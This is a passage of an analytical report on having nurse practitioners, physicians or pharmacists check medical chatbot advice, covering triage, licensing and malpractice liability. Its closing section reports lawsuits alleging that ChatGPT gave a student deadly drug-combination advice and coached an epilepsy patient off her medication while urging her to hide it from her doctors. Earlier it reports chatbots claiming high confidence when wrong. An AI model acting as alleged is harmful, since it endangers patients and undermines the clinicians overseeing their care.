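Risk depends on what happens if the advice is wrong, not only on the type of medical problem. Bladder infections are usually minor, so a system that sorted cases by diagnosis might never show the woman's conversation to a clinician. A better system would prioritize answers that tell people to wait, especially people who mention back pain, fever or pregnancy.

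### Choosing cases by the AI's confidence

A service could also have clinicians check only the answers the AI is unsure about. This works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, but often it isn't. In the psychiatric tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots rated their confidence as "high" every time, so a system that relied on those ratings would not have sent a clinician any of the emergencies the chatbots missed.

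*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that recommends epilepsy drugs. It estimates confidence from how consistently different versions of its instructions lead to the same recommendation, rather than from the AI's own rating of its confidence. With a strict cutoff, 97% of the recommendations it kept were correct, but it kept only 14% of cases. Clinicians would still have to handle the other 86%, so the checking time for 1,000 recommendations would fall only from 83 hours to 72.

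*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites two less encouraging results from 2025. Fanconi and van der Schaar found that using confidence to decide which medical questions to pass on did not improve value for money. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments when they knew an AI had declined to answer than when they had no AI. They may have taken the lack of an answer to mean there was nothing to find. If so, a service that passes difficult cases to clinicians should tell them what the AI was unsure about.

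### A second AI as checker

A second AI could read every answer at any hour for far less than $5.50. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system for judging whether spots on the lungs are cancer. A general-purpose language model settled 76.5% of cases and passed those with low confidence scores to a specialist AI. The combined system scored 0.882 on a measure that balances missed cancers against false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But the language model worked from organised descriptions of scans, which leave out much less than a worried patient does. The paper also recommends keeping a way to refer cases to a human reader.

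The guardrail agent in Google's g-AMIE only had to remove individual advice from messages, and some still got through in 6 of 60 conversations. Judging whether advice is correct is much harder than noticing that a message contains advice.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested whether AI judges can identify how urgently a chatbot has told someone to seek care. The judges agreed closely with a clinician, scoring 0.808 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a mix of cases. In one case, both AI judges thought the chatbot had recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, but the clinician thought it had avoided giving a recommendation when the patient needed a clear, urgent one.

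A second AI would probably be safer if it could only refer answers to a clinician, not rewrite them. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and the second AI flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its sound ones. The clinician would then read 125 of every 1,000 answers, of which 30 would be wrong. If she corrected half of those and introduced errors into 1% of the sound ones she read, the overall error rate would fall to 3.6%. If she read all 1,000, it would fall to 3.45%, but the work would take 83 hours instead of about ten.

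These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that the clinician is as good at correcting the flagged errors as any others. The second AI may flag mainly obvious mistakes, or miss the same ones as the first. A service that uses a second AI should therefore have clinicians read a random sample of the answers the second AI doesn't flag, since only those answers can show what it misses.

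## Whether nurse practitioners can do the checking

Nurse practitioners can probably check a chatbot's advice on common, minor illnesses about as well as primary care doctors can. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from studies of nurses treating patients rather than checking advice. A large American study found that nurse practitioners did somewhat worse than doctors on average with sicker patients, but that performance varied more within each profession than between the two.

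### What the job demands

A checker who reads the conversation of the woman with the sore back has to notice that the chatbot never asked about fever, and judge that the woman's back pain means she shouldn't wait until Monday. If the draft includes a prescription, the checker has to know whether the drug suits the illness and is safe with anything else the woman takes. The checker also has to be willing to overrule an answer that reads well. Leaving sound answers alone is part of the job too, and becomes more important as chatbots improve.

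Doctors train for about twice as many years as NPs. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) describes the two routes. After a four-year degree, a doctor completes four years of medical school and three to seven years of residency, treating patients under supervision. An NP completes a four-year nursing degree, then a one- to two-year master's or a three- to four-year doctorate, with no compulsory residency. The longer training should help doctors most with noticing what the chatbot didn't ask, because that depends on knowing which other illnesses could cause the same symptoms.

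The difference is probably smaller for judging urgency. Many NPs first worked as registered nurses, and much of a ward nurse's job is recognising that a patient is getting worse. But an NP may have little of this experience. *APRN Legislative Updates* (Livanos, 2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required NPs to have 6,000 hours of clinical experience as a registered nurse before getting a licence. Legislators cut this to 2,000 hours and then dropped the requirement.

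Both professions study drugs, and both rely on software to flag interactions because nobody can remember them all. Whether clinicians are willing to overrule the AI depends less on their degree than on their experience and on how their employer treats people who slow the queue down. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists followed far fewer wrong suggestions than beginners did, but they still followed many.

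### How patients fare with nurses and with doctors

*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 18 randomised trials. Six of the trials were British and only three were American. Nurses handled first visits, urgent complaints or long-term conditions such as diabetes, and the researchers compared the nurses' patients with those of doctors doing the same work.

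The nurses' patients did at least as well as the doctors' patients. In the eight trials that reported deaths, with 36,529 participants in total, about 4.8 per 1,000 patients died under nurse-led care and 6.3 under doctor-led care. That difference could be due to chance, and Laurant and colleagues have low certainty about it. They are moderately confident that nurses' patients had slightly better blood pressure and were slightly more satisfied. Nurses wrote about as many prescriptions as doctors but probably spent longer with each patient.

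*Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and colleagues, 2026), a newer Cochrane review, found little to no difference between care led by nurses and care led by physicians. The review drew on 82 randomised trials in inpatient units and outpatient clinics, according to Cochrane's *Nurses match doctors in delivering hospital care*. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the trials included about 28,000 patients in 20 countries and that the risk of death was 1.03 times as high with nurses as with physicians, which is practically the same.

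Chan and Chen found a less favourable result in the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. In December 2016 it let NPs practise without a physician's supervision. Chan and Chen examined 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 emergency departments over the next three years. The departments gave NPs younger and healthier patients, so a simple comparison favours the NPs: 0.8% of their patients had a preventable hospital stay (one that good earlier care might have avoided) within 30 days, compared with 1.4% of the doctors' patients.

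Chan and Chen got round this by using the staff rota. Departments set their rotas months ahead, so the number of NPs on duty doesn't depend on who falls ill that day. Each additional NP on duty raised a patient's chance of seeing one by about 19 percentage points. Chan and Chen could therefore compare similar patients who arrived at the same department at the same hour, weekday and time of year, but on days with different numbers of NPs.

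In this comparison, seeing an NP lengthened the visit by 11% and raised its cost by 7%. It also raised preventable hospital stays by 20% relative to the average, or two or three extra stays per 1,000 visits. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths. The gaps in cost and length of visit were smaller for patients with milder problems and fewer other illnesses.

The Emergency Nurses Association objected to the study when it first appeared in 2022. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* reports that the association's president had concerns about the method and thought the findings minimised what advanced practice nurses contribute. The method is stronger than most in this field because it accounts for NPs and doctors seeing different patients. The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, has since published the study.

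### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

Emergency patients are sicker and harder to diagnose than most primary care patients, so NPs' shorter training is more likely to make a noticeable difference. Nurses in many of the Cochrane primary care trials could also ask a doctor for help. The VA's NPs were formally independent, although at least one physician was always on duty.

The trials may also have been too small to find a difference of this size. A trial would need more than 30,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in preventable hospital stays from about 1.3% of patients to 1.6%. Chan and Chen point out that some of the older trials compared fewer than ten doctors with fewer than ten NPs. But their own results come from 156 NPs in one health system and may not apply to primary care. They cite a study by Currie and Zhang of primary care in the same system,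 where NPs and physician assistants, mostly supervised by physicians, may have done no worse than doctors.

Another difficulty is that the primary care trials didn't all test NPs. Some of the nurses were practice nurses or registered nurses, and the trial reports were often unclear about the nurses' level of training. Laurant and colleagues could not tell which level produced the best results. In one way this makes the findings more encouraging, since an NP has more training than many of the nurses in the trials.

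Most questions people ask chatbots resemble primary care more than emergency medicine, but a checker is needed mainly to catch the exceptions, such as an apparent bladder infection that turns out to be a kidney infection. Nobody triages the patients before they reach the checker's queue. The nurses' good results in primary care may also have depended on their longer consultations, which an NP with five minutes and a transcript would not have.

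### From treating patients to checking drafts

In Google's g-AMIE experiment, nurse practitioners only drafted cases for physicians to check. They scored well, which shows that they can gather information under unfamiliar rules, but the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed g-AMIE's mistakes as checkers.

The experiment with planted errors in messages to patients also used only physicians as checkers. Jabbour and colleagues included NPs and physician assistants in their experiment on biased AI advice, but the participants were diagnosing cases with an AI's help, not approving its drafts. When Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with 100 real patients in Boston, 12 had appointments with NPs, which is too few for a useful comparison.

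Chan and Chen's data do suggest how NPs might check. When treating patients, the NPs ordered more scans and asked specialists for advice more often than the doctors did. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics and less likely to prescribe opioids. Chan and Chen interpret this as a reasonable response to being less sure, because wrongly withholding an antibiotic and wrongly giving an opioid are the more dangerous mistakes. A checker with the same habits would probably send the woman for a urine test that night. That checker would also send more healthy people for unnecessary tests, and so would work better with a chatbot that tends to understate urgency than with one that tends to overstate it.

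The differences between individual clinicians matter even more. In the VA's emergency departments, a randomly chosen NP would outperform a randomly chosen doctor up to 38% of the time. Within either profession, a clinician at the 25th percentile of performance cost about $900,000 more a year in medical spending than one at the 75th, which is about three times the average difference between NPs and doctors. Pay hardly reflected these differences, so an employer could not identify the best clinicians by their salaries.

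An operator could test how well applicants check drafts by giving every applicant, NP or doctor, the same few hundred, some with serious errors and most without. It would then count the errors each person corrected and the sound answers each person made worse. Among VA clinicians who had seen more patients, the gap between professions narrowed in some respects, which suggests that an experienced NP would be a safer choice than a new graduate.

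Small differences in skill could decide whether an NP or a doctor is better value. Suppose a family physician corrects 50% of a chatbot's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers, while an NP corrects 45% and wrongly changes 1.2%. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, then at average wages and five minutes a case, each error removed, after subtracting those the checker adds, costs about $500 with the NP and $660 with the physician. If the chatbot is wrong only 3% of the time, the cost rises to about $3,000 with the NP and $1,900 with the physician. These skill levels are invented, but in general the NP's lower wage is less of an advantage as the chatbot nears the point where checking adds as many errors as it removes.

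### Nurses who already back up a machine or a protocol

In the Indian state of Rajasthan, community health workers can put medical questions to ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot from Microsoft Research and the non-profit Khushi Baby. When it can't answer from its approved documents, it sends the question to the auxiliary nurse-midwives who supervise the health workers, and uses their replies to produce an answer. The nurse-midwives told researchers that they learned from answering the questions but worried about the extra work and being responsible for the answers. The health workers liked being able to ask basic or embarrassing questions in private, and tended to treat the chatbot's answers as authoritative.

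Hippocratic AI, an American company, has a similar arrangement for telephone calls. Its software phones patients for tasks such as checking on them after a hospital stay, and the company says the software does not diagnose. One component monitors calls for signs that a human nurse should take over.

These arrangements take much less of a nurse's time than reading every answer would. But ASHABot's nurse-midwives would not see a question that the chatbot had answered confidently but wrongly.

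Nurses on telephone advice lines have a more active role. They talk to the caller while software prompts them with questions and suggests how urgently the person needs care. Two of the British trials in the Cochrane primary care review tested this. In the first, from 1998, nurses handled about half of the calls to an evening and weekend service without passing them to a doctor, and there were no more deaths than under the usual arrangement. In the second, from 2014, practices offered a call back from a nurse or a doctor to almost 21,000 patients who had asked for a same-day appointment. Over the next four weeks, patients called by nurses had 48% more contacts with the practice than those who got the usual service, and patients called by doctors had 33% more.

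The nurses seem to have been safe, but they postponed much of the work rather than removing it. A clinician checking a chatbot's answers could do the same if she told the patient to see somebody whenever an answer was doubtful.

A telephone nurse has a large advantage over a checker in a queue because she can ask the patient questions. If a woman had burning and a sore back, the nurse's software would require her to ask about fever, even if a sofa seemed a convincing explanation for the back pain. A registered nurse can't approve a diagnosis or a prescription, but she can tell someone to go to urgent care tonight. A service could have registered nurses phone patients whose chatbot answer was to wait, and reserve its NPs and doctors for answers that include treatment.

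### Where an NP may approve alone

As of July 2026, 27 states and Washington, D.C. had given NPs full practice authority, according to an American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) count reported in *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026). AANP's *State Practice Environment* (2026) sorts the other states into two groups. "Reduced practice" states require a career-long collaborative agreement or limit where NPs can do some of their work. "Restricted practice" states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management.

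The difference between collaboration and supervision may not matter much to a company that wants to hire checkers. In a talk published by NCSBN (2026), the researcher McMichael treats them as legally the same, because in either case the NP can't practise without a physician's oversight.

On 1 September 2026 Wisconsin joined the states that let NPs practice independently only after a period of experience. National Law Review's *Wisconsin's APRN Modernization Act* (2026) explains that an NP must first complete 3,840 hours of clinical nursing, nearly two years of full-time work. The NP then needs another 3,840 hours as an advanced practice nurse, working with a physician or dentist who is immediately available and accepts responsibility for the NP's actions. Reynolds (2026) warns in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* that Medicare's billing rules may require a collaborating physician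 even after that.

New Jersey's rules are narrower. 90.5 The Night's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Eliminating Practice Restrictions for Most Advanced Practice Nurses* (2026) reports that qualifying nurses in primary or behavioural care can now practise and prescribe without a joint protocol with a physician. Livanos gives the threshold as 5,000 hours of advanced practice, and nurses must also be certified to care for one of certain patient groups.

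Such limits suit a clinic better than a chatbot. An NP is trained and certified to treat a particular population, such as adults, children or psychiatric patients, while a chatbot gets questions about all of them. A physician's licence has no such limit, although a sensible psychiatrist would not want to approve advice about a baby's fever. A general-purpose service would need to send each case to someone with the right training and the right state licence.

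Where the law requires physician oversight, states also differ in how many NPs a physician can oversee and how much of their work she has to review. Texas generally lets a physician delegate prescribing to at most seven full-time NPs and physician assistants, with exceptions for hospitals and some clinics in underserved areas. Missouri has required collaborating physicians to review at least 10% of an NP's charts every two weeks, and 20% of those in which the NP prescribed a controlled drug. Under the Texas limit, a service with 15 NPs would need three physicians. If a physician reviewed 10% of the checked recommendations, as in Missouri, and spent five minutes on each, the wage bill would rise by nearly a fifth.

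The physician is then a second checker, but she usually reads the chart too late to help that patient. She may still notice that a particular NP often approves advice to wait.

The evidence on whether such oversight protects patients is thin. Many states waived these requirements during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Livanos cites a review of disciplinary records in 27 states that found no rise in cases against advanced practice nurses. Her conclusion that the restrictions have nothing to do with patient safety goes too far, because boards discipline few nurses, often years later, and a missed diagnosis seldom leads to a complaint. If the waivers had caused two or three extra hospital stays per 1,000 visits, disciplinary records would probably not have shown it.

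The number of NPs who can check alone is likely to grow. A $50 billion federal programme for rural health scores states partly on how AANP classifies them, and New Jersey and Tennessee have promised to adopt full practice authority. In spring 2026, Missouri legislators were considering a bill to end collaborative agreements. But another Missouri bill would have required a physician to remain actively involved with every patient and primarily responsible for diagnosis and treatment, so an NP could not have been a chatbot's only checker. That bill had not had a hearing when Livanos spoke.

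### What nurses and physicians want

NPs' organisations want clinicians, including NPs, to review AI's work. AANP's *Nurse Practitioner (NPs) and NP Student Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises two focus groups at the association's annual conference, one of NPs and one of students. Participants said that providers must verify AI's output and that NPs must make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. They also worried about liability, losing their skills and AI eventually replacing them. The groups were small, and people keen enough to attend a conference may not represent the profession.

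Speakers at the 2026 conference also said that AI's work always needs review and that people remain accountable for it, according to SmartBrief's *What nurse practitioners need to know about AI*. One compared the chatbot to a friend who tells you what you want to hear, which is close to what happened to the woman who blamed her sofa. But the speakers mostly had in mind NPs using AI in their own clinics to write notes or answer messages. Reading strangers' conversations all day for a chatbot company is a different job, and NPs might be less enthusiastic about it.

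Chen, Buscemi and Whitfield (2025), in *Navigating the intersection of clinical and artificial intelligence in nurse practitioner practice*, respond to a study that tested ChatGPT on questions from the NP certification exam. They argue that answering correctly doesn't make a chatbot ready for practice, because NPs also bring human connection and judgement about the patient's circumstances. An NP checking chatbot answers from a queue could use that judgement but would have little human connection with the patients.

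Advocates for NPs also say that NPs get results as good as doctors'. Price and Price, one of whom is a practising NP, cite lower rates of safety incidents and malpractice claims among NPs and physician assistants in *A Call to Recognize the Integral Role of Physician Associates*. Lower claim rates are weak evidence by themselves, since clinicians who see healthier patients should face fewer claims. The VA's raw figures overstated its NPs' performance because those NPs saw healthier patients.

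Physicians' groups draw the opposite conclusion from the VA study. Smith, in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an interview on the AMA's website, presents the study as clear proof that NPs' emergency care costs more and is worse. Chan, a physician and economist, is more careful in the same interview. He says that a professional title is only a rough guide to performance and that the findings might not hold in primary care. He wants research on whether training, supervision or decision support can narrow the gap. The AMA campaigns against letting NPs practise independently, which would shift work from its members to NPs.

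National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has campaigned against employers using AI to replace nurses or override their judgement. Its members could see a rule that let one NP approve AI output as a way to employ fewer nurses.

Physicians and nurses both have reason to fear that companies will choose whoever will sign off for the least money. Chan says that health systems know exactly what they pay their staff but may ignore costs that arise later. In his study, NPs' lower wages didn't make up for those costs. Moving a quarter of the VA's emergency patients to NPs would have cost it a net $129 million a year, though only about a fifth as much if the NPs had taken the simplest cases. The VA pays for many of its patients' later hospital stays, but a chatbot company would save on wages and, unless the woman sued, pay nothing when a missed kidney infection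 put her in hospital.

If doctors had to do the checking, a company would still have an incentive to hire the ones who read fastest, or to pay one physician to sign off on the work of nurse practitioners she never speaks to. A regulator could instead set a minimum time per case and publish how many planted errors each company's checkers catch, whatever their profession.

### Pharmacists for decisions about drugs

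For some recommendations, a pharmacist may be a better checker than an NP or a doctor. American pharmacists now train to doctoral level, mostly in how drugs work and when they are dangerous, and they already check for interactions and allergies before dispensing a prescription. Someone has to fill every prescription anyway, so this check would add little delay.

Pharmacists are best suited to checking refills. A pharmacist who could see the laboratory results of the man on lisinopril would know that he needed a kidney and potassium test before another 90 days of tablets. Without those results, she would know only that he had collected the drug on time for six years, and she could not judge the state of his kidneys from that. A service that used pharmacists to check refills would have to give them access to the record and the authority to hold back a prescription.

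Pharmacists are less suited to deciding what is wrong with a patient, but since 2024 England's Pharmacy First service has let them supply prescription medicines for seven common conditions under a fixed protocol. The medicines include nitrofurantoin for uncomplicated bladder infections in women aged 16 to 64. Before supplying it, the pharmacist must ask about signs of a kidney infection, such as fever or pain in the back below the ribs, and refer anyone who has them. The pharmacist would therefore not give the antibiotic to the woman with the sore back, and would tell her to get medical help urgently.

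## Who is liable when chatbot advice harms a patient

When a clinician in the United States approves a chatbot's bad advice, the injured patient can usually sue her and her employer under ordinary malpractice law. A claim against the chatbot's developer is less certain, because courts have decided few such cases and the developer can argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake. A patient who followed a chatbot's advice without a clinician's review may be able to sue only the developer.

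Suppose the man who has taken lisinopril for six years gets an infected boil on his leg. He sends a photo to a telehealth company's chatbot and mentions his blood pressure drug. The chatbot drafts a prescription for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic for such infections, and an NP approves it after 90 seconds. Lisinopril and trimethoprim can both raise potassium, but the chatbot doesn't flag the combination and the NP misses it. Six days later his heart stops. Paramedics revive him, but he has lasting brain damage. To win a negligence claim, he has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused his injury.

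### The nurse practitioner

The nurse practitioner (NP) had a duty to do what a reasonably competent NP would have done in her place. In *Fein v. Permanente Medical Group*, a 1985 California case, an NP consulted a doctor about a patient's chest pain and attributed it to muscle spasm, but the patient was having a heart attack. The state's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have told jurors to judge the NP by a physician's standard, because NPs may also examine and diagnose patients. Other states may set the standard differently.

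The man has a strong claim under either standard. The interaction is well known, ordinary prescribing software flags it, and he had told the chatbot about the lisinopril. The NP can't easily defend herself by saying the chatbot missed it too, because her job was to check the chatbot.

If he had not mentioned lisinopril, jurors would have to decide whether a competent NP would have asked about other drugs or looked them up, which depends partly on what other clinicians do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues against making Doctronic obtain patients' full medical records, because telehealth companies have refilled prescriptions without them for years. An NP could use the same argument to defend not opening the man's full record. The argument would help her less if she had also ignored the pharmacy's record of what he takes, which the memorandum treats as a normal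 basis for renewals.

Following common practice doesn't always protect a clinician from liability. Some states judge physicians by what a reasonable physician would do, not by what physicians usually do. If a state applied that test to NPs and every company gave its checkers 90 seconds, jurors could still decide that 90 seconds was too little.

### The collaborating physician and the employer

If the NP works under a collaborative agreement, the man could also sue the physician who signed it. Signing doesn't usually make the physician liable for every mistake the NP makes, so the man would have to prove that the physician supervised the NP negligently and that proper supervision would have prevented his injury. His heart stopped after six days, so even a diligent physician who read a sample of charts every two weeks, as in Missouri, would probably have reached his chart too late.

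He would have a better claim against the physician if the NP's earlier charts showed that she had approved other dangerous combinations and the physician had done nothing about it. The claim might also be easier in Wisconsin, where a physician who works with a less experienced NP has to accept responsibility for her actions. In a state where NPs have full practice authority, there may be no physician to sue.

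The employer is the more important defendant because it has more money and insurance. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. A telehealth company might try to avoid this liability by hiring checkers as independent contractors, but courts look at how much control the company has over the work. A company that decides how many drafts an NP must read in an hour has a lot of control.

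The man could also argue that the company itself was negligent, for example by setting too fast a pace or not giving the NP interaction-checking software. A Pennsylvania case may affect how far such arguments can go there. Law360's *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked the state's Supreme Court to overturn a ruling that upheld a $207 million verdict against a hospital. The Chamber objects that the hospital must pay even though nobody found any individual employee negligent. Jurors in the man's case might similarly think the NP did as well as anyone could in 90 seconds and still want to hold the company responsible.

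The pharmacist who dispensed the antibiotic could be another defendant, particularly if the pharmacy had also been supplying the lisinopril.

### The developer

If a separate firm developed the chatbot, the man could claim that the firm was negligent in designing or testing it. He could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the chatbot was defective. In some states, he wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless for some kinds of defect. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes checking every refill against a commercial database of drug interactions. He could use this as evidence that a safer design was available.

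The developer might reply that software is a service, not a product. American courts have disagreed on this question. The developer would also rely on the learned intermediary rule, under which the maker of a prescription drug generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, who is expected to apply the warning to the patient. The developer would say it had told the NP to check every draft for mistakes.

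This defence has three weaknesses. The rule is about warnings, so it wouldn't be a defence to a claim that the chatbot should have had an interaction check. A general notice that drafts may contain mistakes also doesn't help the NP find this one. Finally, the rule is based on the manufacturer communicating with the professional, but this chatbot talked to the patient. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to a company that had advertised its contraceptive directly to patients, although most states have not followed it.

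The developer could also argue that the NP's approval, not the draft, caused the injury. A later mistake usually relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability only if it was unforeseeable. It would be hard to call the NP's lapse unforeseeable, because the telehealth company employed her expecting the chatbot to make errors, and in the experiment with planted errors most physicians missed each one.

How jurors divide the blame affects how much the man collects. Suppose they award $3 million and assign 40% of the fault to the NP, 20% to her employer's own negligence and 40% to the developer. The employer owes $1.8 million, because it is also liable for the NP's share, and the developer owes $1.2 million. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the man loses $1.2 million in states where each defendant pays only its own share. In states where he can collect everything from any one defendant, the employer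 has to pay the full $3 million. The employer could also end up paying the full amount if it promised in its contract with the developer to cover the developer's losses.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether jurors would judge a doctor more harshly for making a mistake on an AI's advice. In March 2020, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the decision was one a reasonable physician could have made.

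Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with people in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not juries. Higher ratings mean that participants thought the decision more reasonable:

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
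|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' second figure as 60.07, but 6.07 fits its other results.)

In every group, doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest average rating, which is not surprising, since they had gone against both the AI and normal practice. It is more surprising that doctors who rejected the AI's unusual dose and gave the standard treatment got about the same rating as doctors who gave the unusual dose, and a slightly lower one in 2020.

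A checker who knew of these results would have a legal reason to approve advice that looks standard. She would probably wrongly change fewer sound answers, but she might also correct fewer wrong ones. This incentive may be weakening. Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 in three years, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI became more common.

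The NP in the man's case shouldn't expect the same leniency, even though she also accepted a common treatment. The participants read a short description in which the doctor had no obvious error to catch. Real jurors would hear an expert explain that any interaction checker would have flagged the two drugs, and would discuss the case before deciding. Neither experiment tested how people judge an NP, or a clinician whose only job is to approve drafts.

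### Whether checking moves the blame to clinicians

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in the BMJ in May 2026 that relying on a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They point out that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI's output. In their view, this makes clinicians who already have no time to spare ultimately responsible for systems whose workings they can't see.

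Some clinicians expect to be blamed whatever the law says. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a doctor trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then dies by suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that human review is often only a formality. If so, clinicians would be taking the blame for decisions they had hardly made.

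The main reply is that someone licensed has to answer for a medical decision. The American College of Physicians and the Utah Medical Licensing Board both take roughly this position. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the board argues that it is best placed to judge whether a decision to refill a prescription meets the standard of care. A board can also discipline a licensed clinician but not a chatbot. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) adds that the FDA or an accredited laboratory can test whether a product works in general, and a hospital can test whether it works there, but much of the remaining responsibility falls to the clinician in the room. That clinician presumably knows the patient, while a remote checker like the NP does not.

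These positions are easier to reconcile under a test like the AMA's, which ties a clinician's responsibility to her ability to prevent the harm. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four things a clinician needs for meaningful review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The NP could have rejected the prescription, but she had very little time. According to The Regulatory Review, Nicholson Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles, training and support for as long as they review AI's work. The telehealth company might, for instance, make the NP responsible for checking drug interactions and allergies, give her software to do so, and leave the developer responsible for whether the chatbot can tell an infected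 boil from a skin cancer.

The BMJ argument is therefore most convincing for errors that a clinician can't see. A nurse practitioner can see an interaction between two drugs named in the transcript, so it would be odd to excuse them for missing it just because the chatbot missed it first.

### The same injury without a clinician

Suppose the man asks ChatGPT about the boil instead. He has trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole left over from his wife's bladder infection. He mentions his lisinopril, ChatGPT tells him he can take the antibiotic, and six days later his heart stops. He has no NP, collaborating physician or employer to sue, but he could bring the same negligence and product liability claims against OpenAI, which could no longer argue that a professional stood between its product and the patient.

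OpenAI would also argue that he was partly at fault for taking somebody else's prescription drug, which would reduce his damages in most states and could defeat some of his claims in a few. It would point to its terms as well. In the version that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice, required arbitration of most disputes in the United States, and limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was more. Courts don't always enforce such limits when someone has suffered a serious physical injury.

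A disclaimer is useful evidence for the company, but it is weaker when the chatbot's answers are written as if the disclaimer didn't apply. For example, OpenAI's chatbot might tell a man, in confident and personal language, that his antibiotic is safe with his blood pressure drug, above a notice to check important information. Jurors could reasonably think that he relied on the answer because OpenAI had designed it to be useful.

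In October 2025, OpenAI also published a usage policy that forbids using its services to give tailored medical advice that requires a licence, unless an appropriate licensed professional is involved. ChatGPT still answered individuals' medical questions after that. The policy makes more sense for companies that build products on OpenAI's models. To comply, the telehealth company would need someone like the NP, and OpenAI could then say that the company was responsible for checking the advice. But in the second version of the case, where OpenAI's own product gives the tailored advice, the man's lawyers could cite the policy as evidence that OpenAI knew such advice was risky.

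Developers may also argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech, or that they are immune under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) describes early responses to both arguments. Section 230 is a poor fit because the developer's own system writes the answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he didn't think it was the right framework. In a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI's lawyers sought dismissal on both grounds. The judge let the case continue and wrote that they had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. Character.AI and Google, one of its investors, settled in 2026, so the case won't produce a verdict.

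### Lawsuits over medical advice

The real case most like the man's involves a dangerous combination of drugs. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 12 May 2026. They allege that he told ChatGPT the kratom had made him nauseous, and that it suggested Xanax without warning that the combination could kill him.

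According to Scripps News' *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*, the suit is mainly about product liability and negligence. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without authorization and want the court to pause ChatGPT Health. They cite a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously (CNA, *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*, 2026). OpenAI replied that Nelson had used an earlier version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

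On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in the same city. They allege that ChatGPT planned how she could cut her seizure medication from 400 milligrams a day to nothing over about 25 days, and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February, about two days after her last dose. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' argument that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard she needed. They point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit that users can't override, but give less force to the guidance on regulated medical advice.

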